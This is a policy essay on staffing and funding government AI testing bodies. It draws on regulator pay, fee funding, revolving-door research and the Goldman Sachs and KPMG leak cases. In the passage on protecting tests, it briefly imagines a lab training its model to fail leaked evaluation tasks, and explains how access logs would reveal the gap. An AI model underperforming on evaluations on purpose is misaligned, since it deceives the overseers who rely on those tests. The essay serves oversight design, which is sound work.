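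Higher pay didn't fill the SEC's vacancies quickly either. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress authorized $102.7 million for staff pay and benefits, and the SEC had hundreds of new posts to fill. The ordinary hiring process was too slow, so in 2003 Congress passed a law letting the agency hire accountants, economists and examiners without the usual competition. AISI also needed both higher pay and faster hiring.

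The raise's effect on the quality of the SEC's staff is harder to judge. Several years after it, the agency examined Bernard Madoff's investment business in 2005 and opened an investigation in 2006, but missed the largest Ponzi scheme in history. Its inspector general blamed inexperienced staff and a failure to check basic facts with outside parties. One failure isn't enough to judge a whole agency, and the SEC might have done worse on its old salaries. But the case shows that an agency can raise pay and still assign people who don't understand the business they are examining.

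Good pay also didn't stop the SEC from losing about 15% of its staff in 2025, when the Trump administration was encouraging federal employees to leave.

### An experiment that isolates pay

We can't tell from the SEC's history how much difference pay made, because all its staff moved to the new scale while the job market and the agency's budget were also changing. A better test would offer different salaries for the same job at random. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi did this in Mexico (*Strengthening State Capabilities*, 2013), where a government program recruiting community development workers advertised 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others.

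The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests and had earned more in previous jobs. They were no less interested in public service, which is some evidence against the worry that higher pay attracts people who care only about money. People were also more likely to accept the better-paid job. By the study's estimate, a 10% increase in pay would raise the number of people willing to take the job by about 20%.

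Applying that estimate to AI auditors would be risky. The Mexican program raised pay by a third, whereas matching the labs would take a much larger increase. Far more people can also do community development work than can train a frontier model. The experiment tested recruitment, not whether people stayed for years. It does suggest that a public body can raise pay without losing applicants who care about its mission.

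### Fees on the regulated companies

A legislature that allows higher salaries also has to find the money for them. Many financial regulators charge the companies they oversee, but fees make a regulator financially independent only if it can keep and spend them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises and doesn't need an annual budget from Congress. The SEC also collects fees, mostly on stock trades, but Congress decides each year how much the agency can spend.

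Fees could help an AI testing body grow with the industry. The American testing center's budget stayed flat for three years while the labs' spending rose sharply. But its testing is voluntary, and charging developers for each test would give them a reason to stop submitting models.

The main objection is that a regulator may go easy on a company whose fees it needs, especially if the company can switch to another regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings and loan associations, got 12% to 15% of its revenue from one of them, Washington Mutual. A Senate investigation, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), found that the agency's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years. The agency still relied mostly on the bank's promises to fix them. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the agency two years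 later.

The agency's leaders also believed in light regulation, so fees may not have been the only reason for this leniency. But a body that tests AI labs could depend even more on individual companies for its income. If five labs shared its cost equally, each would provide 20% of its income, a larger share than Washington Mutual provided.

A government can weaken that dependence by making the fees compulsory and setting them by a formula, such as a share of revenue, so that a harsh test result doesn't reduce the regulator's income. It can also apply the law to any company that sells its product in the jurisdiction, so that a company can't escape by moving its headquarters. Companies can still lobby the legislature for lower fees.

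### New York's AI office

New York will soon try funding AI oversight with fees. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and the act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office is called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust).

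Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must register with DIGIT and pay assessments, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The law firm Alston & Bird says the Department of Financial Services is responsible for assessing the fees. The department already charges the banks and insurers it supervises, so it has experience running such a system.

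A developer would find it hard to avoid the fee by moving to another state. The law covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, wherever the company is based, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Washington Mutual's regulator had to worry more than New York's would about losing the company it regulated.

Fees that are small for the companies could pay for a capable office. If DIGIT employed 20 people at $250,000 each, including benefits, the total would be $5 million a year, or $1 million for each of five developers. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic.

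But fee income doesn't automatically raise salaries. The department's staff are state employees, and New York would have to exempt AI specialists from its normal pay rules to pay them much more than other state jobs do. The federal bank regulators had both fee income and a law exempting them from the ordinary pay scale.

DIGIT started hiring late. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act on September 21, 2026 (Infobae, *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas*, 2026), little more than three months before the law takes effect. Other department staff with experience in cybersecurity, AI and technology regulation were already working on the law, and Hochul's administration said more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months.

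The office may not need as many testers as AISI, because much of its work is reading what companies send it. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks. Five companies would send 20 summaries a year, which a small team could read closely. But the team would need at least a few people who could recognise a weak test or a missing result.

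New York plans to get some of that expertise from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. The center will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. It has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. AISI spends about that much in seven months. If the center relies on donors to pay its researchers, it should publish the donors' names and any stakes they hold in AI labs.

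DIGIT will also compete with other public bodies for staff. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, and Illinois will require independent safety audits of AI developers from the start of 2027. Both will probably increase demand for people who know how to test frontier models before DIGIT has had time to build a team.

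## Financial regulators: what studies of career moves find

Economists have made several comparisons, mostly in finance, between officials who later took private-sector jobs and their colleagues. Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who later joined firms that specialise in defending clients against it were tougher on companies than their colleagues, but state insurance commissioners who later joined the insurance industry were more lenient than other commissioners. Some results support the schooling hypothesis, that officials are strict because firms pay for expertise, and others the quid pro quo hypothesis, that officials go easy on firms that may hire them.

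### SEC lawyers and bank regulators

The SEC's trial lawyers take companies to court for false accounting, and many later join law firms that defend such companies. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere.

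The researchers looked for three signs of toughness: how much the SEC collected in damages, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. They didn't count victories, because 93% of the cases were settled, and it is unclear whether a settlement comes from aggressive or lax enforcement.

The 103 lawyers who joined law firms had much the same record as everyone else, except that they obtained larger damages in cases where the SEC collected any. The differences were clearer among lawyers whose new firms often defended clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work obtained 28% higher damages than those who joined one in the middle of the range. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

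These results support the schooling hypothesis, since the firms with the most SEC work probably have the most use for enforcement skills. But lawyers bound for specialist firms were less tough on one measure, criminal proceedings, if they worked in Washington, where the SEC has its headquarters. The SEC also collected lower damages when the defending law firms employed more of its former lawyers, who may still have had friends at the agency. The published version, *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), reports both exceptions but finds that the evidence as a whole favors schooling.

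None of the SEC lawyers went to work for a company they had sued or a law firm they had opposed in court. A defence firm may gain from an aggressive SEC, because worried companies need more legal help. An SEC lawyer could therefore impress a future employer by being hard on its clients. An official who hopes to work for a regulated company would find it harder to impress that company by being hard on it.

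Skill alone doesn't seem to determine where SEC lawyers go next. Plaintiffs' firms, which sue companies on behalf of investors, need many of the same skills as defence firms, and at least one leading plaintiffs' firm earns about as much per lawyer as the top defence firms. Yet SEC lawyers don't move to plaintiffs' firms, according to an article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. If firms were paying only for knowledge of securities enforcement, plaintiffs' firms should be hiring SEC lawyers too.

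The SEC study also has some evidence on hiring from industry. Of 195 records of a lawyer working on a case, 141 involved a lawyer who had come from a private law firm. These lawyers were neither tougher nor more lenient than the others. That is mildly reassuring for governments that hire from AI labs, but information on earlier jobs was missing for most of the sample. Former law firm employees also rarely own millions of dollars of stock in the company under scrutiny, as former AI lab employees may.

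Bank regulators show a similar pattern, though the evidence is less direct. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses 34,064 career histories of people who had worked for American bank regulators, collected from a professional networking site. It compares moves into and out of regulation with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop a dangerous practice, in each state and year.

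In a test they call "admittedly naïve", Lucca and colleagues found that slightly more officials left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, and many more people joined the regulators. If officials won jobs by going easy on banks, fewer should have left at those times. The researchers see this as support for the schooling explanation, because people who know the rules are worth more when regulators are enforcing them. But a bank in trouble with its regulator needs compliance staff anyway, and may hire former officials who were never strict themselves. The data show when people moved, but not how they treated banks.

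The figures on length of service are more reliable. About 88% of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who started two decades later. Staff with a master's degree, law degree or doctorate stayed about two years less than other staff. Several of these agencies had their own pay scales for nearly the whole period, which may have slowed the decline but didn't prevent it.

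Schooling can also harm the public. If officials earn more later by knowing complicated rules, they have a reason to make the rules complicated. Enforcement statistics can't show whether a regulator is strict because the danger is real or to create work for future consultants.

### Insurance commissioners and patent examiners

In each American state, an insurance commissioner checks that insurers have enough money to pay claims. The main method is a financial exam, in which auditors visit the insurer and check that its accounts are accurate. An exam lasts eight months on average, and the insurer pays for it. Afterwards the commissioner can make the insurer correct its published accounts, which may damage its credit rating. Insurers should have an exam at least once every five years, but a commissioner can order one at any time.

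Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, followed 271 insurance commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018. About 37% later worked in the insurance industry. While in office, those who did carried out 9% fewer exams a year than the others and were 13.6% less likely to order one early. Their exams were also 7% less likely to make an insurer correct its accounts. They were especially lenient towards large insurers, the most likely future employers.

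Commissioners who later worked in the industry were slower to examine an insurer when its finances weakened, and they did not make up for it with other penalties, such as restricting its sales. An expert might need fewer exams because she knows where to look, but she should be quick to examine a company in weakening financial health. The findings strongly support the quid pro quo hypothesis.

In their last year before leaving, they ordered more exams, but the exams were still less likely to have bad consequences for the insurer. Tenekedjieva thinks they may have been using the exams to introduce themselves to possible employers.

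This leniency let insurers in states with these commissioners overstate their capital by up to $6 billion, or 10%, before the 2008 financial crisis. The study also roughly estimates that customers may be overpaying by up to $27 billion a year. That figure depends on how much business insurers would have lost if commissioners had made more of them correct their accounts.

Patent examiners aren't financial regulators, but they make many decisions of the same kind, which are easier to compare. They decide whether an invention deserves legal protection and how broad that protection should be. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them.

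The study supports quid pro quo rather than the innocent explanation that examiners join firms whose technology they understand and admire. The extra patents were of lower quality, as measured by citations from later patents. Examiners were also most generous in years when firms were hiring examiners and less generous in recessions, a pattern that admiration for a firm's inventions shouldn't produce.

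### Favours to one future employer

Credit rating analysts work for private companies such as Moody's, not for the government, and judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Many later join the banks and other firms whose debts they rated. Barney Frank, a former congressman, thought it went against human nature to criticise a company while hoping that it would hire you, according to *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019). Two studies of analysts suggest that he was partly right.

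Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared analysts' ratings with those that other agencies gave the same firms. This helps to separate favouritism from real changes in a firm's finances, which should affect every agency's ratings. Before changing jobs, analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of the other firms they covered. The study therefore supports quid pro quo, but only between analysts and their future employers.

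In *The job rating game* (2020), Kempf studied analysts who rated securities made by bundling loans together. She found that banks that brought such securities to market were more likely to hire accurate analysts, and that analysts became more accurate when their chances of a bank job rose. ProMarket reports that the sample consisted of 245 Moody's analysts, 67 of whom went to banks.

Kempf's main finding supports the schooling hypothesis, but with an exception that fits the other study. In their last year at Moody's, analysts who were leaving for a bank became worse at rating that bank's securities. An analyst can therefore work harder in general because she wants a better job, and still favour the firm that offers her one.

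### What firms get from a former regulator

Companies might hire former regulators as a reward for past favours, for their influence or for their knowledge. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines which of these reasons applies, using financial firms that hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015. On the day a hire was announced, the firm's share price rose by 0.6% more than the industry average. Investors evidently valued the hires, but the price rise doesn't show why.

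In the next quarter, the firm's share price was steadier, with movement that didn't come from the wider market about 7.5% below its normal level. The firm also borrowed less. Nothing similar happened when the recruit came from an agency that didn't regulate the firm. The study found little sign that regulators fined the firm less in the two years before or after the hire.

These results fit schooling better than quid pro quo, but they mainly concern what the firm did after the hire. A bank whose regulator has told it to take fewer risks may hire a former regulator as part of the same change, in which case the recruit didn't cause the improvement. The researchers could also see only public penalties. They concluded that any exchange of favours for jobs wasn't "flagrant".

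More recent work on other industries is less reassuring. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) mapped these moves across the federal government. According to Tenekedjieva, an earlier paper by the same two researchers found that companies that hired former federal regulators paid fewer fines but broke the rules more. If so, a low number of fines at such companies is a warning sign rather than proof of good behaviour.

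### What happens when the exit rules change

Comparing people who left with people who stayed can't show whether the hope of a job changed anyone's conduct, because a commissioner who already sympathises with insurers may be both lenient and keen to work for them. Changes in the law on later jobs offer a better test, because they wouldn't affect leniency that came only from such sympathies.

Tenekedjieva found 14 changes to these rules in 12 states between 2000 and 2017. After a state tightened its rules, commissioners who later joined the industry carried out more exams and were more likely to make large insurers correct their accounts. This suggests that the prospect of a job had been making these commissioners lenient and that a cooling-off period helped. But states don't change such laws at random, and some may have acted after a scandal, when any commissioner would have been more careful.

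Federal officials who earn more than a set salary face extra restrictions after they leave, mainly a one-year lobbying ban. In another study, *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) examined payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found an unusual number earning just below that threshold. Some people apparently gave up a little salary to avoid the restrictions. The effect was concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers.

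This is good evidence that regulators care about outside jobs, which both hypotheses assume. It also hints that some of them expect to be hired for their access to their old agency, since a lobbying ban matters most to people whose next employer would want them to contact it.

The same researchers estimated that abolishing all the restrictions would make regulators almost 3% more lenient and save companies about $340 million a year in compliance costs, according to *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary by Drexel University's LeBow business school. This supports the quid pro quo explanation, but it is a prediction, and nobody has tested it by abolishing the restrictions.

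Tighter rules can also put recruits off. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) reports an estimate that they would reduce the supply of people willing to work in government by only 0.14%. That figure is an average for the whole federal workforce, and most federal workers will never get an offer from a company they regulate. A frontier model tester banned from joining any AI lab for a year would give up far more than an ordinary official banned from lobbying, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many testers would be put off.

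### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers were able to observe:

| Study | Later employers | What the researchers could see | Hypothesis it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | Law firms | Civil cases the SEC filed | Schooling |
| Lucca and colleagues | Private sector | Job moves and public enforcement actions | Schooling |
| Shive and Forster | Financial firms | Share prices, borrowing and public penalties | Schooling |
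| Tenekedjieva | Insurance industry | Exams, including how long insurers went without one | Quid pro quo |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Firms that received patents | Decisions on patents | Quid pro quo |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Firms the analysts had rated | Ratings, compared with another agency's | Quid pro quo |
| Kempf | Banks | Ratings and how accurate they proved | Mostly schooling |

The three studies that support quid pro quo all used records of lenient decisions. Ratings and patents are public, so researchers could identify inflated ratings and weak patents. Insurers should have an exam every five years, so researchers could also see when a commissioner had delayed a troubled company's exam. The SEC doesn't publish the investigations it drops, so the data wouldn't show whether a lawyer had protected a company by never charging it.

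Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, raised this objection to the SEC study in The New York Times. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before any case reached court. deHaan and colleagues tried to address the problem by studying scandals with heavy press coverage, where the SEC could hardly avoid bringing a case. Lawyers who wanted to help a company in those cases would have had to bring milder charges. The study found no sign of this, but the test is indirect and can't show what happened in cases with less press coverage.

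Visibility isn't the whole explanation, because Kempf could see all the ratings she studied and still found that better job prospects made analysts more accurate. Her study and Tenekedjieva's both looked at what happened when people's job prospects changed, which is more convincing than comparing leavers with stayers, yet they reached different conclusions. The setting must therefore matter as well as the method. A bank can tell which analysts are good because a wrong rating eventually becomes obvious when the borrower fails to pay, but it is much harder to tell whether a commissioner should have ordered an exam two years earlier.

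Tenekedjieva's explanation is that states regulate insurance, while federal agencies regulate most of the rest of finance, and other research has found state regulators to be more lenient. A commissioner also runs the whole agency and chooses the exam teams, whereas an SEC trial lawyer works with colleagues and supervisors who might notice if the lawyer handled a case unusually leniently.

People who leave for industry also differ from those who stay in ways that researchers can't fully measure. If the most capable officials get the best offers, those who leave will look stricter even if they never thought about their next job. The SEC study tried to account for this by controlling for each lawyer's education and experience, but a degree from a famous law school is a crude measure of skill in court.

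An official's average record can also hide a favour to one company. Suppose an ordinary official catches 80 of every 100 problems. A more ambitious colleague catches 90% of the problems at most companies, but only 40% at the company she hopes to join. If that company has 10 of the 100 problems, she catches 85 in total. She would look stricter in a study of average records, even though she catches half as many problems at her future employer as the ordinary official would.

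A single rule on later jobs is unlikely to suit all these settings. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) recommends that restrictions vary with the agency a person leaves and the role they take. A former SEC lawyer who advises clients on obeying the law would then face lighter restrictions than one who lobbies former colleagues.

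### Applying the evidence to AI testers

An AI tester who leaves for industry will often join a lab whose models she has tested. Her future employer may lose money if she is strict, so her position is closer to an insurance commissioner's than to an SEC lawyer's. But labs also pay for skill at finding dangers, so the schooling effect may be strong in the testing itself and weak in decisions about what to test and how to word the report.

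The small number of labs makes favouritism more damaging and harder to detect. If five labs each have 20 of the 100 problems in the example above, the ambitious official catches 8 at her future employer and 72 at the other four. Her total is 80, the same as her ordinary colleague's, so comparing their overall records would not reveal the favouritism.

Short contracts may add to the problem. The analysts in Kempf's study did worse at rating their future employers' securities only in their last year in the job. AISI hired at least 15 people on 24-month terms, so the last year is half the tenure of anyone who leaves when the term ends.

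The evidence gives some support to a cooling-off period for testers. Insurance commissioners became stricter when their states tightened the rules, and their situation is the closest to a tester's. The SEC results are a reason not to make the period too long, since the prospect of a job may help make officials strict. None of the studies compared waits of different lengths, so it is unclear whether six months would work as well as two years.

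Nobody could repeat these studies on AI testers today. The SEC study included 103 people who left for law firms, and AISI has only about that many technical staff in total. The American center has stopped publishing its research. AISI publishes some findings, but outsiders can't see which tests it considered and dropped, or how a report changed from first draft to last.

The testing bodies could keep those records, even if the records had to stay secret for a while. They could note who decided against a test and why, and save each draft of a finding with the name of anyone who softened it. An independent reviewer could then check the work of people who had left for labs. With so few people to compare, the reviewer would look for suspicious decisions rather than calculate an average.

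Two governments that test the same model could also check each other's findings, as Cornaggia and colleagues compared one agency's ratings with another's. AISI and the American center both had access to Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026. If one of them repeatedly found less danger than the other in one lab's models, the cause might be bias, but it might also be less time, fewer computers or worse access. They would need to run some identical tests under the same conditions to distinguish bias from these other causes.

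## Goldman Sachs and KPMG: confidential information carried out by former regulators

Goldman Sachs and the accounting firm KPMG each hired people from American regulators and then used those regulators' confidential information. In 2014 Goldman used confidential Federal Reserve documents to advise banks. Between 2015 and 2017 KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits its regulator planned to inspect. In both cases some of the information came from people who still worked for the regulator, so a ban on former staff taking certain jobs would have solved only part of the problem.

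### Goldman Sachs and the New York Fed

Rohit Bansal worked for seven years at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks in its region. He was the lead examiner for a midsize New York bank that legal documents call Bank A. In July 2014 he joined Goldman, which was advising Bank A on a possible merger. He worked under Joseph Jiampietro, who had also worked for a bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

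The fullest account is the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), in which an administrative law judge separated the disputed facts in the Fed's case against Jiampietro from the undisputed ones. When Bansal left the New York Fed, he signed a form barring him for a year from accepting pay from Bank A as an employee, officer, director or consultant. Goldman's outside lawyers thought this stopped him only from dealing with Bank A directly. New York's Department of Financial Services disagreed, saying the Fed's ethics office had told Bansal not to work on that client for Goldman until February 2015, according to Inquirer Business' *Goldman Sachs fined $50 million in 'revolving-door' case*. On Bansal's first day at Goldman, Jiampietro asked him to join an internal call about Bank A.

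In August, Bansal emailed Jiampietro parts of an unpublished Fed framework for examining how banks manage risk. Bansal called it "highly confidential" and asked him not to distribute it. Three days later, material from the framework appeared in a Goldman presentation to another bank. Jiampietro said he had never opened the attachments.

Bansal also got about 35 documents from Jason Gross, a friend inside the New York Fed, on about 20 occasions, according to BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*.

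The most sensitive leak concerned Bank A's rating. American regulators give each bank a confidential score for its overall condition, including the quality of its management. Bank A was waiting for its new score before seeking approval for a merger, because a poor one could hinder approval. On September 23, after dinner with former Fed colleagues, Bansal emailed Jiampietro that the management score would not improve. The two men spoke for ten minutes. Within a minute of hanging up, Jiampietro called Bank A's chief financial officer, and they talked for an hour. Jiampietro denied passing on the score in that call, but the judge didn't find this credible. The regulators were due to tell Bank A its score the next day.

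Goldman itself discovered the leak. On September 26, Bansal circulated a confidential Fed analysis during an internal conference call, and the firm's legal and compliance staff began to investigate. Goldman dismissed both men a week later. The New York Fed dismissed Gross the same month and referred the case to prosecutors, according to the Federal Reserve Board (2015).

Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to misdemeanor theft of confidential information. Bansal received two years' probation, a $5,000 fine and 300 hours of community service, and Gross received a year's probation, according to Wealth Professional's *Two years’ probation after man’s reputation was “trashed on the internet”*. The Fed barred Bansal from banking for life, and Jiampietro accepted the same ban in a settlement announced by the Federal Reserve Board (2022).

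Goldman paid $50 million to New York's Department of Financial Services and $36.3 million to the Fed. The Federal Reserve Board (2016) found that the firm had lacked adequate policies and training on regulators' confidential information since at least 2012.

### KPMG's advance lists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms that audit listed companies. It chooses a sample of each firm's audits and keeps its choices secret until shortly before each inspection, so that the firm can't improve the files first. KPMG had been doing badly, with deficiencies in 23 of the 50 audits the PCAOB examined in its 2013 inspections.

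In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. Before leaving the PCAOB, Sweet copied the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year and the criteria for choosing them, and took the files with him on a personal hard drive. KPMG admitted these facts in the SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2019).

Sweet testified that David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality, asked him over lunch on his first day whether the PCAOB planned to inspect a particular client. The next day, by Sweet's account, Middendorf told him to remember who paid him and to be loyal only to KPMG. Within about a week, both Middendorf and Sweet's boss, Thomas Whittle, had the full list of audits to be inspected. KPMG had already locked most of the files for those audits, but it could still prepare staff for the inspectors'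 questions.

Sweet also pressed KPMG to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, an inspections leader at the PCAOB. She sent him confidential information while she still worked there, and joined KPMG in August 2015.

Their next source, Jeffrey Wada, was still at the PCAOB. In March 2016, after learning he had been passed over for promotion, he phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. He was no longer on the team inspecting KPMG, but he could still obtain the team's list.

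KPMG had already issued its audit reports, but this time it could still change the supporting papers, because professional standards allowed another 45 days to assemble them. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list and suggested revisions. David Britt, another partner, told the audit teams that the review was part of a routine exercise covering 35 banks.

KPMG's inspection results improved so much that Whittle worried about how to explain worse results if the lists stopped coming. The inspectors made no comments on general allowances for bad loans, the money a bank sets aside for borrowers who may not repay, although they had often criticized KPMG's work on them before. They also chose two of the doctored audits as good enough to study.

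Wada passed on more lists in early 2017. He called them the "grocery list" and sent Holder his résumé, asking for help getting a job at KPMG, according to *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The final list named 47 companies whose audits were still under way, so KPMG could have changed far more than in 2016. But when Sweet warned one partner that her audit was on the list, the partner became suspicious and reported him. KPMG then told the PCAOB.

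The PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten more banks to replace the ones that the firm had known about in 2016. It found deficiencies in the work on bad-loan allowances at six of them. The comparison isn't exact because the banks were different, but the leak had probably hidden a widespread weakness.

KPMG paid $50 million in a settlement that also covered its staff's cheating on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The PCAOB (2022) fined Scott Marcello, the former head of KPMG's audit practice, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved.

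### Why the KPMG convictions did not last

Six people were convicted over the KPMG leaks, and courts later threw out every conviction. A jury found Middendorf and Wada guilty of wire fraud in 2019. Middendorf was sentenced to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both stayed free while they appealed. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and they argued that an inspection list is neither.

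The government eventually conceded, in a 2023 filing with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (*Motion Information Statement*), that the lists had value only in the "exercise of regulatory power". An appeals court had already reached a similar conclusion about another agency's confidential plans. Holder's conviction was the last to be thrown out, in March 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). All six remained barred from practising before the SEC, and most had lost or given up their accounting licences.

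American prosecutors might have the same difficulty with someone who leaked a government's secret AI test questions, since these are also useful mainly for the government's own work. A lab's confidential results are probably better protected, because the Supreme Court has treated a private business's confidential information as property. To protect its questions, an agency should therefore put clear penalties in its employment contracts and its agreements with labs.

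### The one-year ban for senior bank examiners

A 2004 federal law, 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), restricts where some former bank examiners can work. It covers examiners at federal banking agencies and Federal Reserve Banks who had continuing, broad responsibility for examining a particular bank for at least two months of their last year on the job. For one year after leaving, they can't accept pay from that bank, or from a company that controls it, as an employee, officer, director or consultant. Anyone who breaks the rule faces a ban from banking of up to five years, a fine of up to $250,000 before adjustment for inflation, or both.

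In November 2016 the Federal Reserve extended the ban to more Reserve Bank examiners, including deputies to the examiners who lead the supervision of a bank. It also barred former Reserve Bank officers from representing financial firms before Fed staff for a year after they leave.

The law didn't stop Bansal from joining Goldman, because Goldman wasn't the bank he had examined. It also counts someone as a consultant only if they work directly on matters for the bank, so it was arguable whether it covered work behind the scenes. A clear ban on all work concerning Bank A would have removed his main reason for wanting documents about it. It wouldn't have kept the Fed's risk framework out of a presentation to a different bank or applied to Gross, who still worked at the Fed. The 2016 changes would probably have made little difference, since Bansal had already signed a one-year restriction and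 a dinner with old colleagues isn't formal representation.

The law doesn't cover the PCAOB, but a similar rule would have helped more at KPMG. Sweet would have had to wait until spring 2016 to join the firm. By then the 2015 list was out of date, though the selection criteria might still have been useful. He also couldn't have recruited Holder from inside KPMG in 2015. The rule would have done less about Wada, who leaked while still at the PCAOB. Because he had moved to inspecting another firm, a ban based on his last year's work might not have stopped him from joining KPMG.

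### What an AI tester could leak

There seems to be no public record of a similar leak from a government AI testing body, so the comparison with AI is an inference from these two cases.

Test questions are the most obvious secret a former government AI auditor could take to a lab. The lab could train a model on a whole set of leaked tasks at once, whereas KPMG had to revise its papers one audit at a time. Even a list of topics would help the lab, as the PCAOB's focus areas would have helped KPMG.

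Testing schedules matter more in the EU, where the AI Office can start an evaluation itself, than when a lab submits its model voluntarily and already knows the date. A company with advance warning could prepare its documents and rehearse its staff. Testing dates could also reveal when a rival plans to release a model.

For an AI lab, the closest equivalent to Bank A's rating is a competitor's unreleased test results. A lab that learned a competitor had failed a security test could move up its own launch or approach the competitor's customers. The information might be useful for only a few days, but that is still longer than Bansal's, which was useful for less than a day.

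### Protecting the tests

An AI testing agency could start by giving staff access only to the tasks and results they need. This would have made it harder for Wada to get the KPMG lists. In a team of ten, most people may need to see most of the material, but the agency can still record who opens each file. It can also block copying to personal drives and end a tester's access to a lab's material as soon as the tester begins job talks with any lab. Bloomberg Government reported that the PCAOB tightened the security of its internal data after the leaks.

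Access logs show an agency which tasks to replace after a tester leaves, and can help it find out whether a leak has affected the results. They can't stop someone from remembering a question or reading a list over the phone. Suppose the agency has 200 tasks of similar difficulty, and the logs show that a tester who joined Lab A had opened 120 of them. Lab A's next model completes 30 of those 120, or 25%, but 40 of the other 80, or 50%. A gap that large would be a good reason to suspect that the lab had trained the model to fail the tasks she knew. The agency would need to have assigned tasks to testers at random, because otherwise the ones she saw might have been harder.

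The agency can also shorten the time in which a leak can be exploited. KPMG now locks its audit papers within two business days instead of 45 days. A lab could similarly hand over a fixed version of its model before the agency chooses the tasks. A leak of the tasks would then not help the lab with that model, although the lab could still use it to prepare its next model.

Limits on contact are harder to design. Testers and lab researchers have often worked together and go to the same conferences, so banning all contact would be unrealistic. A narrower rule could forbid current staff from discussing tests or unreleased models with former colleagues at labs, and require them to report anyone who asks. That might prevent careless remarks, but it probably would not have stopped Gross and Wada, who already knew they were breaking the rules.

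Goldman's compliance staff and a KPMG partner discovered the leaks, which neither regulator seems to have found itself. An AI testing body should therefore give lab employees a confidential way to report stolen test material. Its agreements with the labs could also require the labs to report such material themselves and not to use it.

Those agreements should also cover what a lab can learn without hiring anyone. If an agency tests a model on the lab's own servers, the lab may be able to record every test question. Replacing the questions after a tester leaves would then achieve little unless the lab had agreed not to keep or train on them.

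## Nuclear regulators in the United States and Japan

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent decades building its own expertise. It trains its inspectors, stations some of them at power plants for years, and bars certain employees from owning shares in nuclear companies. But between January 2025 and April 2026 it lost 510 permanent employees and hired 59. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator relied on the industry for technical knowledge and belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The regulator that replaced it is more independent, but recruited most of its first staff from the bodies that had failed.

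### How the NRC trains its inspectors

NRC staff qualify in three steps, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025). Recruits first study alone, in class and on the job. They then usually take an oral exam, in which a board checks whether they can apply what they have learned to real situations. Later they take courses to keep their knowledge current. In the office that reviews reactor licences, people with enough experience can skip most of this if their branch chief checks their knowledge and a division director approves.

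An AI testing body could copy both routes. A recruit from a lab could quickly show that she knows how to train a model, while a biologist might need months of practice. An oral board could show each of them a misleading score from a model test and ask what might have produced it.

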